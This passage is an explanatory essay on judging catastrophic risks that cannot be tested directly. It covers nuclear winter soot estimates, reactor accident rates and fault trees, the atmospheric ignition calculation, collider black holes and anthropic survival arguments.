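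This change was not ad hoc, since it implies that smoke with less organic carbon should last longer. The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 provided a further check on the black carbon estimate. They put about 900,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and many of the same scientists inferred from its rise that it contained 2.5% black carbon. A very different figure would have suggested that the earlier one was compensating for an error in the model.

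Alan Robock, one of the scientists on the Canadian study, told Eos in 2019 that the observations "validated our previous calculations". Mike Mills, an atmospheric scientist who had not taken part, went further and said the study showed that models predicting devastating global effects from a regional nuclear war were accurate. The study showed much less than that, because the test began with smoke already 12 kilometres up and ended when the smoke had gone. It did not test how much soot a burning city produces, whether the fire would lift the soot that high, how much the ground would cool, or what would happen to crops.

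The scale also differs. Two per cent of 300,000 tonnes is 6,000 tonnes of black carbon, while forecasts for a war between India and Pakistan have assumed about 5 million tonnes, more than 800 times as much.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot comes from 2007 work by Robock, Toon and colleagues. They considered a war in which India and Pakistan explode a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities. They estimated the soot from the fuel in densely populated areas and assumed that the fires would lift it to the upper troposphere. In their climate model, the soot then rose on its own into the stratosphere and cooled the earth by about 1.25°C for several years.

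In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fire instead of assuming how high the soot would go. They modelled a 15-kiloton explosion over part of Atlanta and multiplied the result by a hundred. No firestorm formed. The fires produced between 3 and 4 million tonnes of soot in total, but only about 0.2 million tonnes rose above 12 kilometres. As Scouras and colleagues note, the Los Alamos team found negligible effects on the climate.

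The two groups differ only modestly on how much soot the fires would make. They disagree mainly about how much of it would get high enough to last, and their figures for that differ by a factor of 25. The Canadian smoke can't settle this disagreement, because both groups accept that soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight and rises.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the result depended on the choice of place and weather. The simulated part of Atlanta was suburban, with far less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city, and the wind was too strong for a firestorm. They also objected that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes of the fire. Reisner's team responded with simulations with much more fuel, and still did not find severe cooling.

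A group at Livermore reported in 2020 that the cooling depended heavily on the density of the fuel. In their simulations, smoke from densely built areas rose high enough to cool the climate for several years, while smoke from sparsely built areas stayed low and rain soon removed it. If the group is right, each side's conclusion may hold for a different kind of target. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that smoke from firestorms in their simulations reached the stratosphere only with the extra heat that water vapour releases when it condenses.

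Past city fires have not resolved the question. In 1945 American bombers burned 69 Japanese cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Robock and Brian Zambri estimated in 2018 that these fires put about half a million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, but they could not distinguish any cooling from natural variation in the climate. This result is probably only weak evidence against nuclear winter, because the fires were spread over six months and the expected cooling was small enough for ordinary variation to hide.

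Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a country that would starve after its own attack cannot credibly threaten to strike first. A sceptic could say something similar about the other side, since Robock openly hopes his findings will help to get rid of nuclear weapons. Such suspicions are a good reason to check everybody's assumptions, but they are not evidence about physical questions such as how much fuel there is in Lahore.

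### The National Academies' assessment

In June 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a review that Congress had ordered. The review, which included no new model runs, concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how a war would go, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond.

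The climate step does look stronger than the others. Coupe (2019) put 150 million tonnes of soot into two different climate models, and both produced summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. One model removed the smoke faster, but its cooling was no weaker. This supports the claim that so much soot would be disastrous, but not the claim that a war would put that much into the stratosphere, because the researchers supplied the figure themselves. Ross likewise describes broad agreement in the wider literature that large amounts of high-altitude soot would cool the earth substantially, and conflict over whether so much would get there.

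The committee warned that historical city fires may be poor analogues for future ones, because building materials, city layouts and fire safety standards have changed. This makes Hiroshima weaker evidence for how a modern city would burn, but it doesn't favour either side. A concrete city may burn less completely than a wooden one, but modern buildings also contain plastics, which produce more soot per kilogram than wood. The blast can also put out flames or leave rubble that smoulders and later starts larger fires, and researchers understand little about how rubble burns.

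The last steps are also hard to test. Agricultural scientists have studied gradual warming far more than sudden cooling, and the committee doubted that reversing the results for warming would predict the effects of cooling. Farmers would have almost no time to adapt. How many people starved would also depend on whether governments kept trading food, which no climate model can predict.

The committee stressed that uncertainty grows with each step in the chain. Suppose a forecast multiplies six inputs, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all six errors go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 64. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the result would still typically be wrong by a factor of about five.

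An error in the amount of soot does not produce a proportional error in the darkness, though. With an optical depth of 2.3, 10% of the light from an overhead sun gets through. Doubling the soot reduces that to 1%, which would make little difference to a crop that was already dying. Halving the soot raises it to 32%. For a full-scale war, then, overestimating the soot matters much more than underestimating it. For a regional war, where the soot estimates are far lower, errors in either direction matter.

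To reduce the uncertainty, the National Academies recommended a series of projects in which several groups run their models on the same inputs. Researchers at each stage would estimate plausible upper and lower limits for their results, which the next stage would use as inputs. For example, climate modellers could all start from the same amounts of soot at the same heights, so that differences between their results would not come from disagreements about fires. The committee also wanted better maps of what could burn in cities, measurements of smoke from urban fires, and plume models that include moisture. It proposed standard scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, since many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals would allow.

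These comparisons would show whether Los Alamos and its critics disagree about the physics of fire or only about the fuel and the weather. Ross complains that scientists at the weapons laboratories don't collaborate with those at universities, and a shared set of inputs would partly make up for that. But models can agree with one another and still be wrong, so researchers also need measurements from a very large city fire. Since nobody is allowed to start one, they would need aircraft and instruments ready when one broke out by accident, much as Hobbs and Radke flew into the smoke over Kuwait.

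A United Nations panel is also studying the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war. Ross expects its report in 2027, and it will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988.

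## Reactor accidents: probabilities too small to measure

Operating a reactor is the decisive test of its safety, and electricity companies do it every day, whereas nobody may burn a hundred cities to test the forecast of a nuclear winter. But if engineers claim that a design will have a catastrophic accident once in ten million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), no operating record will ever be long enough to show that they are right.

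In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called the truth of such claims a trans-scientific question, meaning a factual question that science cannot answer.

### Eight billion mice

One of Weinberg's examples was the effect of weak radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that American regulators allowed for people near nuclear plants, should raise the rate by 0.5%. An experimenter would need about 8 billion mice to detect that rise with 95% confidence, and 195 million to detect it with even 60% confidence.

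The numbers are this large because halving an effect roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Weinberg notes that 10 million mice would be enough at about thirty times the dose. But researchers would then have to infer the effect of the small dose from that of the larger one, and the result depends heavily on the relation they assume between dose and effect. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the effect grows with the square of the dose. If it does, and 30 roentgens still double the mutation rate, 150 millirems would raise the rate by only 0.0025%.

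### The 3/n rule

His other main example was the rate of catastrophic reactor accidents, for which calculations gave figures such as one in ten million per reactor-year. He wrote that people might have to build 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years to measure such a rate directly. That comes to ten million reactor-years, in which they would expect one accident.

Even ten million reactor-years without an accident would not establish the claim. If accidents are independent and happen at a rate of *r* per reactor-year, the chance of having none in *n* reactor-years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*⁻ʳⁿ for small *r*. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* accident-free reactor-years is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million accident-free reactor-years.

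The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* puts the world's experience so far at just over 20,000 reactor-years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Age Distribution* counted 417 reactors in July 2026, and that many would take about 70,000 years to accumulate 30 million reactor-years. If all 20,000 reactor-years had passed without an accident, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 accident in 6,700 reactor-years.

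Refuting the claim takes much less time than establishing it. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance of even one accident in 20,000 reactor-years is 0.2%, so a few accidents would be overwhelming evidence against it. People will find out fairly soon if a type of reactor is dangerous, but they could run a very safe one for thousands of years without being able to tell it from one that is only fairly safe.

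### Fault trees

Engineers cannot wait that long, so they calculate the rate instead. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a safety system to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers can often take the failure rates of the parts from experience, since pumps and valves break down often enough to count.

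Suppose, with invented figures, that a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The core then melts if the emergency cooling fails, either because both of its pumps fail or because the one valve they share sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Adding the valve gives 11 in 10,000, and multiplying by the rate of burst pipes gives about one melted core in 900,000 reactor-years. The calculation is useful even to someone who distrusts the total, because it shows that a stuck valve is ten times as likely to disable the cooling as the failure of both pumps.

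Weinberg distrusted the totals for two reasons, the first being that they were so small. He did not elaborate, but a tiny probability usually comes from multiplying several larger ones, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of General Electric, which in 1966 put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year because three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years. He also describes Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators in March 2011. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in a hundred billion.

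Weinberg also objected that nobody could prove the trees included every way for a reactor to fail. In the invented example, if a technician leaves both pumps switched off 1 time in 100 and nobody thought to include this, the true rate is ten times the calculated one.

Analysts have since found omissions. They developed detailed models of fires only after one at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). They began to model reactors running at low power or shut down after a later French study found that core damage could be about as likely in those conditions as at full power. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson concludes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005) that fault trees are a good way to find weaknesses but cannot give the total risk, because no method finds every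 chain of events that leads to an accident.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from whole power plants in this way. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's advisers, wondered whether they dared attempt it. Sixty people worked on the study, which took three years and cost about four million dollars.

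The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It also estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed a thousand people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many in an American town. Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove they had included every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

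By then, reactors of the kind studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/*n* rule, this showed only that the rate of fuel melting was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The calculated rate was 300 times lower.

After complaints about the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but found serious faults in how Rasmussen's team had used it. One concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If the other two also failed in 1% of the cases where one did, all three would fail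 one time in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher.

They could not say whether the estimate for core melts was too high or too low. The study had handled shared causes of failure badly, but it had also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency. They were sure only that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were. "That's exactly right", he said, which comes close to calling the question trans-scientific.

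The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident in the study's results. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that they were too optimistic by a factor of less than four, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sided with the Lewis committee. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, the Commission said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

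### The accident record

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits*, published by the National Academies, notes that light-water reactors, the type in the study, had then run for only 700 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of an accident in that time is about 3.4%. Rasmussen argued that his estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, and at the upper end of that range, 1 in 2,000, the chance is about 30%. The accident was therefore more than eight times as likely at the higher rate as at his central estimate, which makes it evidence for the higher rate over the central one.

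Weinberg thought that most of the discrepancy came from differences between this reactor and the ones Rasmussen had analysed. That explanation implies that other light-water reactors should do better, so it is not ad hoc, and Weinberg described how to check it. If the world's light-water reactors reached 2000 without another core melt, people could be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 3,000. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 did not affect this test, because that reactor was of a different type. But Raju lists a partial melt in 1989 at Greifswald in East Germany, which had light-water reactors. A 2012 count that Siu and colleagues cite leaves Greifswald out as questionable, so even counting the accidents takes some judgement.

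By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight accidents with core damage in that time: the three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald. He compares this record with the rates that companies have calculated for three newer designs.

| Source of the rate | Core damage per reactor-year |
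|---|---|
| Calculated by Rasmussen's team in 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculated for three newer designs | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |
| Observed worldwide to 2012 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Observed, with Fukushima counted as one accident | 1 in 2,500 |

Even if Fukushima counts as one accident, Raju calculates that the probability of a true rate of one in ten million or lower is about four in a trillion trillion. This refutes the claim that the world's reactors have, on average, been that safe. It is weaker evidence about the newer designs, because the accidents all happened at other kinds of reactor. Raju replies that his conclusion holds even if safety has improved exponentially over time or varies widely between regions.

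Siu and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, object that such statistics treat all reactors as interchangeable. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, calculated rates range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 12,500. But they accept that a large gap between the statistics and the calculations is a good reason to re-examine the models.

This is a dispute about the bridge assumption that old reactors are a guide to new ones. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* observes that, after an accident, people in other countries commonly reply that they don't build or operate their reactors that way. They may be right, but if they exclude another country's accidents from the record, they should also exclude its years of safe operation, which leaves them with less evidence that their own accident rate is low.

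Reactors have probably become safer. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied precursors, which are mishaps that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. Precursors are far more common than accidents, so they provide more data. The study, which covered mainly Western reactors, found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate of core damage close to the calculated rates. This is good evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because the method uses parts of the risk calculations it is meant to check.

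The years since Fukushima add little evidence about the accident rate. The world has accumulated at least another 4,750 reactor-years since the end of 2012, and the World Nuclear Association lists no significant accident in that time. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate is below about 1 in 1,600 per reactor-year, which doesn't rule out even the historical rate of 1 in 1,900.

### Weinberg's remedy

Weinberg wanted scientists to first settle whatever they could through experiment and criticism from their peers. For example, they can say that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine shut down, the result would be a catastrophe without further safeguards. But whether all the rods could ever fail together is trans-scientific. The experts agreed that the chance was extremely small, but only some considered the event incredible.

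He favoured adversarial hearings for questions of this second kind. A company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States already had to satisfy a licensing board, and opponents could cross-examine the company's witnesses. He left questions of value, such as whether a technology is worth its cost, to politics.

Weinberg knew that cross-examination is better at revealing whether a witness is honest than whether he is competent. He still thought it would force experts to admit where their knowledge ended, which they were often reluctant to do. He was also inclined to credit public debate with making American reactors safer. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet engineers had built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, because they thought accidents that would require them were not credible.

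Engineers can sometimes make an unanswerable question matter less. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the radiation the original rules allowed, so regulators had less need to know exactly what harm the permitted dose would do. In his later essay, Weinberg recommended reactors that rely on physical laws instead of pumps and valves to prevent accidents, and thought their accident rates might be a thousand times lower. Nobody can measure that figure either, but it should depend less on assumptions about which parts fail independently.

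### Brooks's objection

Harvey Brooks, a physicist at Harvard, found Weinberg's distinction useful. But in a letter to the journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, he objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet.

The objection is fair. Weinberg's trans-scientific questions include which fields of research deserve support, which no experiment could settle because it is partly a question of value. They also include how weak radiation affects mice, which somebody might work out by better understanding how radiation damages genes, without counting mutations in 8 billion animals.

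Claims about reactor accidents are harder to classify, because whether they can be checked depends on the rate claimed. In 1972 nobody could have checked an accident rate of 1 in 3,000, but today's operating record is long enough to provide some evidence about it, if the reactors are similar enough to count together. A rate of one in ten million can't be checked by waiting, because engineers will have replaced the design long before it has run for the 30 million reactor-years the check would need. Weinberg's later remark that time "annihilates uncertainty" about accident rates is therefore true only of fairly high rates.

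### Between science and pseudoscience

An estimated accident rate of one in ten million only half meets the four-step objection's demand for testability, because a few accidents would refute it but no practicable record could confirm it. It would be wrong to call the estimate pseudoscience, since engineers have tested many of the parts and revise their trees after a fire or a flood exposes a gap. But it is not an established result either. "Trans-scientific" is a useful word for this position because it describes a question that is factual but that nobody has settled.

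The word does not, however, distinguish modest claims from extravagant ones. In 1975 nobody could measure a rate of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 10 million, but the second went much further beyond the evidence. Saying how far each rate goes beyond the evidence is more informative. If the world's 20,000 reactor-years had all been free of accidents, the upper limit on the accident rate would be 1 in 6,700, which is only three times the first rate but 1,500 times the second.

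Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, similarly doubted in a footnote to its report that fault trees could justify high confidence that the rate of core melts was well below the limit set by experience. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to mention this difficulty whenever they used the study's overall results to compare nuclear power with other risks.

None of this shows that reactors are dangerous, since a calculated accident rate can be too high as well as too low. But an underestimate matters more. A true rate below one in ten million would change little, whereas a mistake in the calculation could mean that the true rate is thousands of times higher. The chance of a mistake is surely much greater than one in ten million.

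## Atmospheric ignition and collider black holes: ruling out a disaster in advance

Before the first nuclear explosion, and again before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that a single trial would destroy the world. After a reactor accident, most people are still alive to correct the estimate it proved wrong. Nobody could count on that in these two cases, so physicists had to look for evidence against the danger before anyone ran the experiment.

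### Would a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the American atomic bomb, asked whether the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the air nearby, and the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his colleague Arthur Compton as later saying, "It would be the ultimate catastrophe". Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that ignition was "incredibly impossible", as Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. Konopinski did this before the first test in July 1945, and in 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument as Los Alamos report LA-602.

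The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. It loses energy mainly as radiation, which electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained. If this factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

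To find the gain for each nucleus, they multiplied half the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre (half, so as not to count each pair twice) by the size of the target that a nucleus presents, the average speed of approach and the energy per reaction. At a temperature of 116 billion degrees, the nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres per second. The energy per reaction is 17.7 MeV (an MeV, or million electronvolts, is a convenient unit for single nuclei). The gain is then

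½ × (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>−24</sup>) × (1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 17.7,

or about 1.3 million MeV per second.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every direct hit causes a reaction, that every reaction releases as much energy as one of the most energetic kinds, and that all of this energy stays in the air where it is released. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But they called it disquieting that the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 116 billion degrees.

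The margin of 1.6 is what remained after the physicists had chosen values for the uncertain quantities that favoured disaster, so it is less alarming than it would be as a best guess. A bomb would also have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature. Heating just the nuclei in that much air would take about 23 megatons, roughly a thousand times the energy of the 1945 test. The physicists estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way. A hydrogen bomb might do better, because it loses less of its energy as radiation. But in such a large volume of hot air, the electrons would also lose energy to the escaping light, and the physicists thought this extra loss would make a chain reaction impossible.

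The calculation was a partial test that relied mostly on theory. Its bridge assumption was that the known laws of radiation still hold in air far hotter than anyone had studied. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they asked for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

A later test showed that their caution was sensible. On 1 March 1954, scientists from Los Alamos exploded Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons but that yielded 15. They had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recount in *Probing the Improbable*. If a similar omission had made the true gain in air twice the calculated gain, a margin of 1.6 would have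 been too small. The argument about the atmosphere was safer than the forecast for Castle Bravo mainly because it used upper limits where the forecast used best estimates.

The 1945 test showed almost at once that a bomb of that size would not ignite the atmosphere. James Conant, one of the leaders of the bomb project, watched the test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash was so much longer and brighter than he expected.

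### Black holes that do not evaporate

Physicists at CERN designed the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, to smash protons together in collisions of 14 TeV, or 14 million MeV. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be far stronger over tiny distances than anyone has measured, and such collisions might make microscopic black holes. Some people feared that one of these would sink into the Earth and swallow it.

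Physicists expected any such hole to vanish in about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had seen a black hole do this, so critics asked what would happen if the theory was wrong. Some physicists replied that in quantum mechanics anything has some tiny probability of happening. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that no critic's argument had relied on this tiny probability, and that a tobacco company could use the same reply to dismiss the link between smoking and cancer.

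Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave a much better answer in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They thought there were very strong reasons to believe in Hawking radiation, but assumed for the sake of argument that it does not exist and worked out what else would then have to be true.

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei. A proton with an energy of about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts that hits a proton at rest produces a collision as violent as the collider's. If cosmic rays are protons, about 10<sup>22</sup> collisions at least this violent have happened on the earth since it formed. The collider would make about 10<sup>17</sup> over its working life. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which split their energy among 56 protons and neutrons, the natural collisions would still outnumber the collider's by more than a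 thousand to one.

That argument is incomplete because the products of the two kinds of collision move at different speeds. Two protons in the collider meet head-on, so a black hole might come out slowly enough for the earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so the black hole would keep moving at almost the speed of light. Ordinary matter would slow an electrically charged hole. The earth would stop charged holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the sun would stop heavier ones. Both have lasted for billions of years, which rules out a danger from charged holes. A neutral hole would typically hit about one particle on its way through the earth and fly out the other side.

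The age of the earth is therefore not evidence against neutral, stable black holes. Giddings and Mangano doubted that they are possible, because a black hole would lose its charge through a process that relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, but they still took the possibility seriously.

They next calculated how fast a trapped hole would grow. This depends on the number of dimensions, because extra dimensions determine how far the stronger gravity reaches. They assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the earth and the slowest inside a dense star:

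| Dimensions, including time | Time to consume the earth (at least) | Time to consume a dense star (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

With seven or more dimensions, the sun would die before the black hole did any harm. The six-dimensional case is worrying, as are some five-dimensional ones, in which the earth might last only a few hundred thousand years.

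### The evidence from old stars

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the sun packed into the volume of the earth. A neutral black hole crossing one passes through far more matter than it would in the earth, and slows down as it swallows and deflects particles. If there are six dimensions, the heaviest black hole the collider could make would stop after passing through 6.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> grams of matter per square centimetre. A white dwarf as heavy as the sun has twice that much along its diameter.

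A strong magnetic field makes cosmic rays radiate away their energy as they approach a star, so Giddings and Mangano considered only white dwarfs with fairly weak fields. They calculated that even in the worst case, where cosmic rays are all iron nuclei, a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

If collider black holes could destroy the earth within the sun's lifetime, heavy white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields should not survive much longer than about a hundred million years. But astronomers have found much older ones. One of the eight that Giddings and Mangano list, WD1236-495, is 1.1 times as heavy as the sun and at least a billion years old.

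This is close to an ordinary refutation. The hypothesis of danger implied something about stars that anyone with a good telescope could check, and that implication was false. The forecast was therefore testable, contrary to assumption (D), although its direct test was the feared experiment.

As Duhem would point out, a defender of the hypothesis could still blame an auxiliary assumption, such as the estimated mass of a star. Giddings and Mangano note that another measurement gives a lower mass for one star on their list. But the defender would have to explain away the survival of every suitable old star, and most of the other uncertain quantities have already been set to values that favour the hypothesis.

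Neutron stars provide a partly separate check. They are dense enough to stop any of these holes, but their magnetic fields are so strong that few energetic cosmic rays get through. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays striking the ordinary star would make neutral black holes, and some would reach the neutron star because magnetic fields do not deflect neutral objects. This argument is less secure, since it works well only if a reasonable share of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons.

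The earth's survival since the collider began making high-energy collisions in 2010 is weak evidence against a black hole disaster, because even in the dangerous cases a trapped hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the planet. The old stars are a better test than running the collider.

### Is our own survival evidence?

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that we should not be reassured by the earth's survival of natural hazards for more than four billion years, because nobody can look back on a history in which their own planet was destroyed. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, anyone able to consider the risk would be on a planet that had escaped. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only those who survive an event can record whether it happened.

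One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. If every heavy white dwarf had collapsed long ago, astronomers would still be here to notice that they were missing. Tegmark and Bostrom make the same point about the other planets. None of them, from Mercury to Neptune, has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact). Very old stars are also still common.

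This remedy does not work for vacuum decay, another disaster that people feared from colliders. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of more stable space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. We could not see another star destroyed this way, because the bubble would reach us at the same time as the light.

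Tegmark and Bostrom limited the risk of vacuum decay by using the fact that the earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the big bang, later than many other habitable planets. If such catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because most regions would be destroyed before later planets could produce observers. They calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years. An earlier safety report had estimated that nature would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. Together, the two results put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

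*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* points out a serious error. If a catastrophe destroys planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first four billion years is the same whether it formed early or late. When it formed matters only if the catastrophe can also prevent planets from forming. Vacuum decay could do that, but most of the other dangers Tegmark and Bostrom discuss could not.

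Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry about survival to natural disasters such as giant eruptions. Suppose a disaster has probability *P* of happening in some period, and people survive it with probability *Q*. Among those who are alive afterwards, the probability that it happened is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this is 0.05 divided by 0.55, or 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, so they conclude that survivors will underestimate the danger. They say that if nobody can survive the disaster, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record.

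The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the conclusion does not follow, because a long period of survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a planet's record covers 11 periods and shows one eruption, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. Compare an eruption rate of 1 in 2 per period with a rate of 1 in 11:

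- Life survives all 11 periods with probability 0.14% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 280.
- Among planets where life survives, exactly one eruption has a probability of 39% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower. This favours the higher rate by a factor of about 4.

Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate, which is the rate observed in the record, by about 70 to 1. Thomas reads the argument for an anthropic shadow as including the factor of 4 but omitting the factor of 280, although he admits that he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to determine.

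A defender might reply that we can't treat our own existence like any other observation. In response, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the earth and would have been there whatever happened to it. The Martian can clearly count the earth's survival as evidence of low risk, and someone on the earth who knows the same facts has no reason to disagree. Thomas concedes that his analysis depends on disputed philosophical choices about how to reason from one's own place in the world.

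*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the two leading theories of anthropic reasoning to the Cold War. It supposes that the chance of extinction was either 99% or 10%, with both equally likely beforehand. Under both theories, people who find themselves alive afterwards should think there is only about a 1.1% probability that the 99% figure was right. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends simple estimates from past frequencies, though its author admits he may be missing something, since so many clever people accept the anthropic shadow.

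The critics seem to be right. If they are, our survival is stronger evidence of safety than Tegmark and Bostrom thought, even for vacuum decay. The universe has gone 13.7 billion years without a bubble reaching us. By the 3/*n* rule that applied to reactors, this puts the rate below about one in 4.5 billion years, a stricter limit than the one in 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained at the same 95% confidence.

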